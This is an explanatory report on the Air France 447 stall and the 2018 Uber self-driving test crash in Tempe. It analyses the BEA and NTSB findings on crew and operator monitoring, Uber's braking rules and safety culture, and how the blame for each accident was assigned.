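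The crew lacked a clear leader. The less experienced copilot was nominally in charge, but his colleague, who also had a management post at the airline's operations centre, soon took the lead without a formal handover. Neither told the other clearly what he was trying to do. The pilot flying never named a target altitude or nose angle, so his colleague had no stated target to check the flying against. Regulations did not require teamwork training for two copilots flying with one standing in for the captain.

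The captain's return probably could not have made up for this. He had no time to question the copilots about the previous minute and a half. No one can know whether he would have stopped the climb if he had stayed in the cockpit.

### The causes in the final report

The BEA set out the accident as a succession of six events:

1. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and the measured speeds disagreed. The autopilot disconnected and the controls changed to alternate law.
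2. Inappropriate control inputs destabilised the flight path.
3. The crew did not connect the loss of speeds with the procedure for it.
4. The pilot not flying noticed the deviation late, and the pilot flying corrected it too little.
5. The crew did not recognise the approaching stall or react at once, and the aircraft left the range of speeds and altitudes it could sustain.
6. The crew never diagnosed the stall, so they made no inputs that could have ended it.

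Five of the six events that the BEA, the French investigation agency, said led to the accident describe the crew's actions, but most of the contributing factors it listed concern training and cockpit design. The pilots had not been trained at high altitude in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure. The cockpit gave no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed, and the design of the stall warning and flight directors also contributed. The BEA also listed the pilots' weakened teamwork and poor management of the startle effect.

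The industry's response to earlier incidents was another factor. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France captains reported nine losses of airspeed readings on A330s and A340s, and seven of the reports mentioned a stall warning. After the accident, the airline found six more incidents in its flight data. Airbus and Air France concentrated on the probes, and the first batch of an improved model reached the airline on 26 May 2009, six days before the accident. The airline, the manufacturer and the authorities considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and no flight had strayed far from its path. Nobody noticed that crews were not using the procedure, so each safe landing seemed to confirm that this backup worked.

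### Pilot error or design

The argument over blame had begun a year before the final report. When the third interim report came out in July 2011, the BEA's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, told reporters that "the situation was salvageable", according to the Mail & Guardian's *Air France crash blamed on pilot error* (2011). Air France defended its pilots. The trade publication FlightGlobal reported that the airline complained to the European regulator about the "misleading stopping and starting" of the stall warning. The pilots' union SNPL insisted that this pattern had misled the crew, and threatened to withdraw its help because the BEA had dropped a recommendation on the warning shortly before publication.

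The BEA replied that the recommendation was premature because it concerned angles of attack so extreme that test pilots had never flown them, and because the human factors group still had to examine the crew's lack of response. In 2012 the BEA did recommend a review of how the warning works at very low measured speeds. The union was right about the design, but its argument applies only to the period after the captain's return, when the aircraft was already deeply stalled.

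According to the Flight Safety Foundation, Troadec later said that many people had expected the BEA to identify who was responsible, or even guilty, although that was never its role.

Salmon, Walker and Stanton (2016), in *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure*, objected to treating the crew's loss of awareness as the explanation. They used the idea of distributed situation awareness, in which people and equipment jointly hold knowledge of a situation, and argued that the whole system of crew, cockpit and aircraft lost awareness, not just the pilots. Much of the evidence fits this, including the lack of a message about the airspeeds and the difficulty one pilot had in seeing the other's stick inputs.

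The crews of the 13 earlier flights also failed to use the procedure, but they kept control. If they coped with similar gaps between crew and equipment, those gaps cannot be the whole explanation. A defender of Salmon and colleagues' view could answer that a system is still badly designed if it stays safe only with some of its qualified crews, and both points can be true. The final report is also closer to their view than its list of six events suggests, since most of its contributing factors concern equipment, training and organisation.

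The sidesticks are not linked, so moving one does not move the other. Code7700 argues that linked sticks would have revealed the pilots' contrary inputs. They might well have helped when the pilot not flying turned back to the failure, apparently believing that his colleague was correcting the climb. However, the two pilots worked against each other only briefly, and the pilot not flying had already seen the climb on his instruments and asked for a descent. On the TAM flight, both pilots pulled back at once. The BEA did not recommend linking the sticks.

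The BEA paid more attention to another missing cue, the feel of the stick. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot who holds altitude while losing speed has to pull the stick further and further back, which warns of an approaching stall. In alternate law, the A330 needs no such pull. The certification authorities had accepted this because the aircraft had automatic protections against leaving its safe limits, but the form of alternate law on flight 447 removed the protection against stalling, and the stick still gave no warning. The BEA thought this could have contributed to the pilot's failure to recognise the approaching stall.

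The BEA agreed with critics of the missing angle-of-attack display. It wrote that only a direct reading would let a crew quickly identify the aircraft's aerodynamic state, and asked regulators to consider requiring one. Such a display could have provided the visual confirmation that the spoken warning lacked. But the pilots did not act on the three correct and matching airspeeds they had for half a minute during the stall, so they might have disbelieved an angle-of-attack reading too. The display would also have gone blank soon after the captain returned, unless designers had changed the rule for rejecting data at low speed.

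### The assumption about the crew

FlightGlobal described the crew as being as fundamental to the aircraft's operation as its wings. It concluded that the behaviour of flight 447's pilots had invalidated the assumptions about pilots' skills used to certify the aircraft.

Certification is based on a crew with no exceptional skills and an appropriate training programme, but the BEA found that no method existed for establishing whether a programme was appropriate. The evaluations carried out when the A330 entered service had not produced any training specific to the loss of airspeed, although Airbus had relied on training when it graded that failure "major". The BEA concluded that the crew had not behaved as expected when the failure was graded, and that confirming the grade would require more evidence from flights in service.

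The safety model also assumed that pilots would retain the skill of stall recovery, although after basic training an airline pilot is unlikely to experience even the approach to a stall more than a few times in a career. *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017), an article on the sociology blog Work in Progress, summarises a study of how cockpit automation limits the experience that pilots gain, and notes that even extremely safe systems have a low but persistent accident rate. The BEA judged that the combination of the stall warning's design and pilots' training did not produce the expected behaviour reliably enough.

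The BEA's broadest criticism was that the safety model did not allow for a surprise that made a crew fail at both initial control and diagnosis. On flight 447, the unstable flight path made the fault harder to understand, and the crew's confusion made the aircraft harder to control. The BEA called this a "common failure mode". Suppose crews fail at initial control in one case in a hundred, and at diagnosis equally often. The two failures would coincide once in ten thousand cases if they were independent, but could coincide as often as once in a hundred if the same surprise caused both.

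## How Uber's test cars came to depend on one operator, 2015 to March 2018

Uber founded its Advanced Technologies Group in 2015 to develop self-driving cars. The group grew from 40 employees to more than 1,000 by the time of the Tempe crash. Several things besides the person in the driver's seat could have guarded against a software mistake in its Volvos. By March 2018, Uber switched off Volvo's own system, which could brake for pedestrians, whenever Uber's software was driving. It had also removed the second employee, who could watch from the passenger seat, and it rarely looked at recordings from the camera that filmed the driver.

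Uber had previously relied on its operators to compensate for a known software fault. According to road.cc's *Uber warned over safety issues with its self-driving cars*, the company knew before a 2016 trial in San Francisco that its cars had a flaw in how they crossed bike lanes. It told the backup drivers to take control as they approached intersections with such lanes, so they knew where to expect the fault.

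### Volvo's emergency braking

The Volvo XC90's factory system could warn the driver and brake for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. It worked for pedestrians at up to 43 mph and could slow the car by as much as 28 mph. Uber tested at up to 45 mph, so the system might not have helped at the very top of that range.

Volvo gave Uber the access it needed to make Volvo's collision-avoidance system switch off automatically. The NTSB accepted that the shared radar frequencies and conflicting brake commands were technical difficulties, but found that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its abilities. In some respects, Uber's software was worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's system. By December 2018, Uber and Volvo had solved the technical difficulties and had both systems working together.

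### Pedestrians away from crosswalks

When Uber's software labelled an object, it gave tracking from some sensors priority over others and favoured the most recent observation. It could predict that a person would cross away from a crosswalk only while it labelled them a pedestrian. If it labelled a person pushing a bicycle as a bicyclist, it would normally predict that they would travel along the lane.

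Uber's software could recognise a pedestrian anywhere, but it was not designed to allow for one crossing away from a crosswalk. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers, which is slightly too broad.

Uber's operators knew that people crossed there. The NTSB's final report describes operators as meeting jaywalking pedestrians "routinely" in its description of the training, but "occasionally" in its analysis. Either frequency counts against Uber, because its cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times. Meeting a jaywalker on only one trip in a hundred would have meant 500 encounters. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated such crossings when testing in a city and had not adequately managed the risk.

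### Holding back the brakes

Uber held back braking for one second in an emergency because it feared false alarms. *Business Insider* reported such false alarms in a 2018 investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. Engineers said the software sometimes mistook the shadows of tree branches for moving objects, and that the car would then stop or call for remote help. An Uber spokesperson denied this and said the cars stopped only for actual branches.

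In November 2017, according to the same investigation, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard on its own. They argued that such manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. A few weeks later they restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking. The email went out two days after a product document set a goal of no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a year-end demonstration. Some employees suspected that a smoother ride was part of the motive, though the engineers gave only safety reasons in the email.

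The NTSB did not date the braking rules, so it is uncertain whether this email introduced them. The rules the NTSB described still allowed some hard braking after the delay. Its *Vehicle Automation Report* gives a limit of 7 metres per second squared on deceleration and a limit of 5 metres per second cubed on how quickly the braking could build up.

These limits left the operator with the hardest cases. At 45 mph, a car travels 20.1 metres per second. Braking that builds up at the permitted rate takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, and in that time the car covers 25.9 metres and slows to 15.2 metres per second. The rest of the stop takes:

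15.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.5 metres

The total is about 42 metres, so a stationary obstacle was an emergency if the software recognised it within that distance and could not steer around it. Police tests showed that the Volvo could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that stretch of road, which would stop it in about 22 metres. For an obstacle between 22 and 42 metres away, full braking could have prevented the collision, but the software would not brake fully.

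The car travels another 20 metres during one second of reaction time, so the human stopping distance is also 42 metres. The operator therefore generally had to see the hazard before the software classed it as an emergency to prevent such a collision by braking. An operator who saw it later could still swerve or reduce the force of the impact.

An emergency by definition needed more braking than the software was allowed to use, and a one-second delay increased the braking needed. The car would therefore brake hard by itself only if, during that second, the obstacle moved or the software changed its estimate of the danger.

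The NTSB thought a brief delay could be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the delay with the rule against braking merely to soften a crash, and found that the combination had increased the risk of testing on public roads. Fear of false alarms is also a weaker reason for that rule than for the delay, because by the time the rule applied, the software had spent a second checking whether the hazard was real.

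### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two operators, whom Uber called the pilot and co-pilot. The pilot sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The co-pilot used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, the co-pilot also called out road signs, helped navigate and kept in touch with the base.

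Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. It told the NTSB that the change allowed it to put more cars on the road, and that a new tablet had made recording events simple enough for one person. Recording an event in a moving car now took one or two taps. If *Business Insider*'s dates are right, the engineers turned off hard braking weeks after Uber went from two people in each car to one.

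The NTSB agreed that the tablet had simplified the work, but the remaining operator had more to do than before and had to look away from the road to do it. One software engineer told Business Insider that this was like watching a phone 10 to 15% of the time. The NTSB also regarded the co-pilot as another person who could spot a hazard, and as a reminder to the pilot to do the job properly. Beene and Levin noted that Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, still used two operators.

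In a statement attached to the final report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg wrote that Uber had dropped the observer because everything was going so well, and he called this automation complacency on the company's part. Uber did not include the car's good performance among the reasons it gave the NTSB, and its engineers described software with hundreds of known problems. A simpler explanation is that Uber wanted to test more cars with the same staff.

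A second person does not guarantee safety either. Flight 447 had two pilots at the controls, and neither identified the stall. But a co-pilot in a test car would have sat beside the operator for the whole trip, which would probably have discouraged the operator from streaming a television show.

### The operator's job and training

Besides monitoring the road and the software, operators now had to report unusual events themselves. The NTSB's documents differ on when operators were meant to step in. According to the operations report, they were to take over for any unsafe manoeuvre, such as running a red light or drifting into another lane. According to the automation report, they were to intervene in an emergency if a collision was truly imminent, but not if the software had merely misjudged the situation. An operator following the narrower instruction would have had almost no time to decide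 which was happening.

Applicants had to be at least 21, with one to three years' driving experience depending on age and a fairly clean record. They did not need a commercial licence, because the Volvos were too light to require one. Training lasted at least three weeks:

- The first week covered company policies and ordinary driving of the test car.
- In the second, trainees practised on a closed course and on the road. Motorised dummies played pedestrians, and the trainees learned to scan for people both on crosswalks and away from them. They also learned to operate the software and studied its limitations, then took a written test and a driving test.
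- In the third, a mentor accompanied them on public roads and decided whether they were ready.

Uber therefore trained its operators for an event that its software had no built-in way to predict. The training was sensible, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge or driving experience as a factor in the crash. But the drills tested people who knew they were in training and that a dummy might appear, so they could not show how the same people would behave after months of uneventful laps.

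The operator in the crash started work in June 2017 and trained for the two-person arrangement. Uber assigned her to work alone from 25 October. By the time of the crash, she had spent 152 hours supervising the software and had completed the Tempe loop 73 times with it in control.

Her shifts ran from 4 pm to 2:30 am, with one 30-minute break and two 10-minute breaks. Uber required operators to take a break after four and a half hours of continuous driving and recommended one every two and a half hours. Even the recommended interval was five times Bainbridge's half-hour limit, though that limit applies only loosely to city driving. Uber had no fatigue policy beyond a February 2018 email reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without punishment.

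Uber had operators hover their hands and a foot over the controls to keep them vigilant as well as quick to react. But the NTSB found that the company had failed to recognise the risk of automation complacency or to develop effective measures against it.

### Who watched the operators

Uber prohibited operators from using hand-held phones while driving, on penalty of dismissal. Instructors went over the rule in the first week, and posters near the drivers' lounge in Tempe displayed it.

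The inward-facing camera could have shown whether operators obeyed the phone rule. Managers were supposed to check recordings at random, but Uber told the NTSB that they checked them infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Uber kept no record of checks that found nothing wrong. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, despite its stated penalty.

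These 18 cases can't be used to estimate how common phone use was, because managers had looked at very little of the video and Tempe alone had 254 operators at the time of the crash. The cases do show that Uber learned of operators' phone use either before it began sending them out alone or within a few months of doing so.

The move to one operator also weakened managers' review of recordings. Uber encouraged operators to report one another's violations, and managers mostly checked recordings after such reports. An operator working alone had no colleague in the car to report them. The NTSB found no evidence that, before the Tempe crash, anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator involved. No colleague had reported her, and she had received an award for her overall performance in the last quarter of 2017.

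No department was responsible for fixing this. The group had a technical team for system safety, but no operational safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also acted as safety manager. Uber said it had safety policies and procedures, though not a formal plan.

The NTSB concluded that this inadequate safety culture helped create the conditions for the operator's long distraction. Safety culture is a loose term, and investigators can easily find fault with it after an accident. Some of the board's evidence, such as inconsistent drug testing, had no direct bearing on this crash. The unused recordings are much stronger evidence, because Uber already had the equipment for regular checks, which could have revealed phone use.

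### Warnings inside the company

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing-operations group, emailed the head of the self-driving unit, Eric Meyhofer, and six other executives and lawyers. According to The Information, which published the email that December, Miller warned that the software was dangerous and that backup drivers lacked proper training or kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage".

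Miller wanted Uber to put a second operator back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). Smart Cities Dive reported his complaint that Uber had not promptly investigated several incidents, including one in which a car drove on the sidewalk.

Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with those Uber gave the NTSB. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes him as writing that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, which would be about 14 times that month. Uber's records listed only 37 crashes and incidents in roughly 18 months before the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. The records covered only cars under computer control, while Miller may also have counted damage during manual driving.

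He also wrote that backup drivers had to take control every one to three miles. That would be roughly four to eleven times on each lap of the 11.2-mile Tempe loop. Operators might still become complacent at that average rate, because some stretches without a takeover can be much longer. The car in the Tempe crash had driven itself for 19 minutes without one.

Business Insider described another email to Meyhofer that a lead safety driver sent a couple of days before the crash. It set out safety drivers' complaints about their management and working conditions, including long hours, poor communication and, above all, working alone. Several engineers also thought that Uber tested too little in simulation and on closed tracks before using public roads, and one called its simulation "almost nonexistent".

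Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Like its competitors, it had judged its software partly by how far the cars drove without human help. Rewarding long distances without a takeover gives operators a reason to hesitate before taking over, which makes them less reliable as a backup.

Both emails came too late for a reasonable company to fix much before 18 March, though it could have stopped testing. By then, Uber had decided about five months earlier to use one operator, and the phone violations dated back to the previous year.

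### What the rules required

No federal or Arizona official had to approve Uber's tests. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, while the states regulate how people drive them. NHTSA had no standard for automated driving systems. It also did not require automatic emergency braking, so Uber broke no federal standard by switching Volvo's system off.

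NHTSA had published guidance in 2016 and 2017. The 2017 version listed 12 areas of safety and invited companies to submit voluntary assessments of their own work, which NHTSA did not judge. Uber submitted its first in November 2018. In March 2015, the engineering body SAE International had also issued voluntary guidelines for road tests, which covered the training and oversight of operators.

States could demand more, and California had regulated such tests since 2014. It required a permit, and a company testing with an operator inside had to give its operators special training, test under controlled conditions first, and report crashes and software disengagements. The NTSB preferred this approach to Arizona's, but acknowledged that nobody had comprehensively studied whether such state rules made testing safer.

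In August 2015, Arizona's governor issued an executive order that allowed automated cars on public roads as long as someone, in the car or elsewhere, could direct the car if necessary. The order did not require companies to apply for permission. Ordinary traffic law still applied, including a ban on watching video while driving.

A new order followed on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash. Companies testing cars with nobody inside now had to declare in writing that the cars met federal standards or had an exemption, and that they could reach a safe condition by themselves if the system failed. The state had no process for checking these statements. Under the order, cars with a person inside only had to comply with existing laws and regulations. Uber had submitted no statement, because its cars always carried an operator.

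## The Tempe crash and the US investigation's findings

### The last 5.6 seconds

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was walking a bicycle across the northbound side of Mill Avenue at a spot with no crosswalk. Uber's test car, on its second lap of the evening, was approaching in the right-hand through lane, and she was crossing from its left to its right. The table is based on the NTSB's timeline, which investigators built from the car's recordings.

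| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | System's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | Radar detects her and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary; not in the car's path | Lidar detects her as a new object with no history |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary; not in the car's path | New label, no history |
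| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Same label, so the software uses her history |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Loses her history at each switch |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary; not in the car's path | New label, no history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Same label, so the software uses her history |
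| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary; partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Steering plan no longer works; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Suppression ends; alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the software |

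The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The car had already slowed by nearly 6 mph, mainly because it was about to turn right at the next junction.

The software changed its label for Herzberg at least seven times, and after each change it disregarded her earlier positions. Because it then had only one position and no speed for her, it usually assumed she was standing still. The NTSB did not explain why Uber built the software this way. One plausible reason is that a new label can mean the sensors have picked up a different object.

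The lost history explains only part of the failure. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact the label stayed at "bicycle", so the software had a short history to use. It still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to bicycles there. Marc Green's *Death By Uber 1*, a human-factors review of the crash, puts her average walking speed at 6.3 feet per second. At that pace she moved about 2 metres towards the car's lane in that time. So even with a steadier label, the software might also have needed to give more weight to her sideways movement.

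The NTSB report is less clear about why the software never labelled her a pedestrian. One passage attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, but the analysis says the software could identify pedestrians and only failed to assign a crossing goal to those outside a crosswalk. The second account fits the design better, but it doesn't explain why the software mislabelled her. The board says only that identifying objects is hard for any such system.

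At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software finally placed her partly in the car's lane. It again classified her as stationary, so it planned to pass her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Within 0.3 seconds, this was no longer possible.

The software then recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but held back its braking for one second. Its only alert came with the gradual slowdown that followed, 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, issued in May 2018, had stated that the system was not designed to alert the operator. The final report corrected this, but the alert had come too late to help.

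### Where the operator was looking

The car spent 39 minutes on public roads that evening and was moving for 31.5 of them. Video from the inward-facing camera shows the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the moving time, or nearly 11 minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same section of Mill Avenue during the first lap. At 45 mph, a car covers more than 500 metres in that time.

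In roughly the last three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, about once every eight seconds. Seven of these glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9. The final glance lasted about 5 seconds, during which the car travelled roughly 100 metres, and she looked up about one second before impact.

Most of the 23 glances were too short to hide a hazard for long, which may be why looking down had caused no harm earlier in the trip. Herzberg was crossing the road during one of the longer glances.

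The evidence about what the operator was looking at is strong but indirect. Before setting off, she had placed her personal phone at the bottom of the console, out of the camera's view. According to records the police obtained, her account streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 pm. She told investigators that the phone had been in her bag and that she was attending to Uber's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no interaction since a disengagement 19 minutes earlier.

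Green reports that she gave a different account, in which she was only listening to the show and was watching a second phone for work messages on Slack. If that is right, Uber's demands on her attention played a larger part, though her eyes were off the road for just as long.

She had responded properly to an alarm on the same trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She recorded the event on the tablet and switched the software back on ten seconds after that. Before the crash, with no alarm to prompt her, she did not take over in time. One successful response to an alarm proves little about her general reliability, but it makes a lack of knowledge or skill an unlikely explanation for the crash. The NTSB also ruled out fatigue and impairment from alcohol or other drugs. Nobody had tested her for drugs,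 though a police specialist who examined her at the scene found no grounds to do so.

### How much time an attentive driver had

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. It focused its analysis on the moment 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car came out of a long curve. Herzberg had just entered the next lane, and the car was 243 feet (74.1 metres) from the point of impact. Even a careful driver might not have seen her earlier, because drivers in a curve do not usually look outside their own lane.

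The NTSB did not publish the following calculation, which uses its figures. At 44.8 mph the car travelled 20.03 metres per second. With the braking that police tests had measured, 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity (0.92 g), it needed 22.2 metres to stop. It could therefore keep its speed for another 51.9 metres before the driver had to brake:

(74.1 − 22.2) ÷ 20.03 ≈ 2.6 seconds

The NTSB's own figure is 1.9 seconds. The board appears to have subtracted the car's stopping time, about 2.1 seconds, from the 3.9 seconds that remained. That gives 1.8 seconds, and rounding probably explains the difference. But the car barely slowed during those 3.9 seconds, and a car braking steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in the same time at full speed. A driver who braked after 1.9 seconds would therefore have stopped about 14 metres short of Herzberg.

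Applying the same correction to the NTSB's other starting point, the first radar detection at 350 feet, raises the available time from 3.5 seconds to about 4.3. The board summed up its estimate as 2 to 4 seconds, so the correction slightly strengthens its conclusion.

In those 2.6 seconds, a driver had to notice a person in dark clothing at night, realise that she would not stop, and move a foot to the brake. Her bicycle had no side reflectors. A driver who was 0.4 seconds late would still have hit her, but at about 27 mph instead of 39, and she would have had slightly longer to get clear.

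It is harder to settle whether drivers could have seen her in time. On the car's forward-facing video, she becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found it much brighter than the video suggests, and judged that the streetlights would have lit her path well enough. In a police test, an officer driving the car spotted a colleague with a bicycle when the car was 637 feet from the crash site. But the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew someone would be there, so that distance is closer to an upper limit than a typical result.

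Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that some normal drivers would also have hit her, noting that she appeared far from an intersection and walked straight into the car's path. The objection has some force, because the NTSB concluded only what was likely, and drivers vary. But pedestrians were not so rare there. The city counted 66 in a day on a 500-foot stretch of the road that June, although a nearby event had probably raised the number. Uber's operators had also trained for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and had encountered them on the road.

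By the time the operator looked up, braking could no longer prevent the collision. The car was about 18 metres from the pedestrian and would have needed about 20 metres to stop, even if the operator had braked instantly. She began to steer about a second later, a normal delay for someone who has just looked up at an unexpected hazard.

### What the software's brakes could have done

A similar calculation shows how close the software came to being able to stop. These sums are also not the NTSB's. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.31 metres per second. Its recorded speeds over the last 1.2 seconds put it 22.3 metres from the point of impact. The deceleration needed to stop within a given distance is the speed squared divided by twice that distance:

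19.31² ÷ (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 metres per second squared

That is about 0.85 g, more than the software's limit of 0.71 g but less than the 0.92 g the car could achieve. Full braking at that instant would have stopped the car with about 1.6 metres to spare. But brakes take time to reach full force, and a delay of a tenth of a second would have used up more than that margin.

Because the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, the software's rules ruled out hard braking altogether. If it had braked at 0.71 g from the start of the emergency, the impact speed would have been:

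√(19.31² − 2 × 6.97 × 22.3) ≈ 7.9 metres per second

This is about 18 mph, less than half the actual speed of 39 mph. The calculation assumes that braking reached its limit at once, but Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase. At the permitted 5 metres per second cubed, braking that started from zero would have reached only about 6 metres per second squared by impact, and the car would have hit her at about 35 mph.

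On these figures, if Uber had dropped both the one-second delay and the rule against braking only to soften a crash, but had not let the braking build up faster, the impact speed would have been only about 4 mph lower. The board's analysis paid much less attention to the limit on build-up, though it accounted for most of the difference in impact speed in this case.

### Reruns of the crash

Volvo simulated how its factory-fitted system would have responded if it had been switched on. Its engineers created 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle, based on the videos. In every variation she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and the sensors worked perfectly. The system identified her as a collision risk at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking 1.4 seconds before impact.

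The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of the 20 variations, even though the simulated driver did nothing. In some of those, the car only slowed down, which gave her time to walk clear. In the other three variations, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

The 20 variations were not equally likely, so the result does not mean the system had an 85% chance of saving her. Perfect sensors are also a generous assumption for a dark-clothed pedestrian at night. According to the NTSB, the system could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph when braking for a pedestrian. From roughly 43 mph, that would leave about 15 mph, which is hard to reconcile with the three impacts at under 10 mph.

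That warning alone might not have been enough. By the method used above, a driver would have had about 1.3 seconds after the warning to begin full braking. The operator had taken three seconds to respond to the earlier disengagement alert, although no collision was imminent then.

Physical tests give some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, tested the same model of Volvo at the same speed, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed track. The car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had found that a Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment avoided a crossing adult at up to 37 mph, slower than the Tempe car was going. BloombergQuint's *Uber Death May Have Been Avoidable With Volvo's Technology* reported that David Zuby, chief research officer of an insurers' group,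 thought it "possible" that Herzberg would have lived if the system had been able to intervene.

These results agree well enough to show that the factory system would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe, but not that Herzberg would have survived.

Uber ran a different test, feeding the sensor data from the crash into a September 2018 version of its own software. According to the NTSB's automation report, this version labelled her a pedestrian at 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and started to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact. At 4 seconds the car was about 76 metres away, so with a correct prediction it could have stopped at a steady deceleration of only 0.27 g, with no emergency and no need for a human to take over.

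That makes the rerun useful for identifying what went wrong, but it is weak evidence that the new software would handle unfamiliar situations safely. Uber had rewritten the software after studying this crash, and its engineers knew what the sensors had recorded.

### The probable cause

In November 2019 the NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system, because her personal phone had distracted her visually throughout the trip. It listed these contributing factors:

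- Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks
- Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators
- Uber's lack of adequate means of dealing with operators' automation complacency
- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired
- the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

The board traced the three failings at Uber to an inadequate safety culture.

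The board's judgement of Herzberg was more tentative than this list suggests. It took the level of methamphetamine in her blood as a strong sign of impairment, and the car's headlights would have been visible to her from 350 feet away. But the investigators could not tell whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs there prohibited crossing. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away.

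The NTSB named one operator's inattention as the probable cause and the design of her job as a contributing factor. This seems hard to reconcile with the board's own analysis, in which it found humans "very poor at this task" of monitoring automation and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

Green agrees with much of the analysis but calls the conclusion astonishing. In his view, the operator was comfortable looking away because she had already completed dozens of uneventful laps. He argues that nobody could have stayed focused on the same road for that long, while Uber had ample time and resources to design against the problem.

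Green thinks the board made this choice because "probable cause" is a technical term for the last event before an accident, while earlier events become contributing factors. He compares it with a widely repeated figure from the US road safety agency NHTSA, which attributes 94% of crashes to drivers. The agency says in its small print that the figure identifies the last failure in the chain of events and does not assign cause or fault. But Green does not think the NTSB applied even this rule consistently, because it listed Herzberg's step into the car's path only as a contributing factor, although it was just as close to the impact.

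The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because the operator's inattention could be predictable and still cause the crash. The complacency research explains why a lapse was likely, and the sight-distance analysis shows that it mattered. The board's ranking is weaker, because it gave no reason for placing the operator's failure above Uber's. Leaving Volvo's braking system on would probably also have prevented the crash or made it less severe, and a colleague in the passenger seat might well have prevented it.

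The link to complacency is less certain than the NTSB's wording implies. The show began streaming at 9:16 pm, about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so the operator's attention had not simply faded during a dull drive that evening. Trust built up over earlier shifts could still explain her behaviour, but then she should have looked away more as she completed more laps. The final report gives no figures for her earlier shifts, or for how often other operators looked down. Without them, it is hard to tell whether her behaviour was an effect of the job or her own choice.

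Green's claim that no one could have done the job also goes too far. Preventing this crash did not require months of unbroken attention. An operator who looked down for only a second at a time would still have had part of the 2.6 seconds to react. Green adds that the Tempe operator could expect the car to ask her to take over in good time, as he says cars at this level of automation do. Uber's instructions did not promise that and told operators to watch the road themselves, although the earlier disengagement alert may have encouraged her to rely on being warned.

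The board addressed all six of its new recommendations to organisations: two to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials and one to Uber. It criticised Uber's design or management in seven of its 19 findings, and the operator's inattention is the subject of two. Reading only the first sentence of the probable cause gives a misleading impression of where the NTSB thought changes were needed.

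Landsberg, the vice chairman, refused in his attached statement to call the crash an accident because it was "predictable and avoidable". He wrote that automation "performs remarkably well most of the time and therein lies the problem". He found both the operator and the company complacent. He also stressed that the operator knew the phone rule, and said that pedestrians bear some responsibility for their own safety. He wanted NHTSA to issue safety regulations instead of voluntary guidance.

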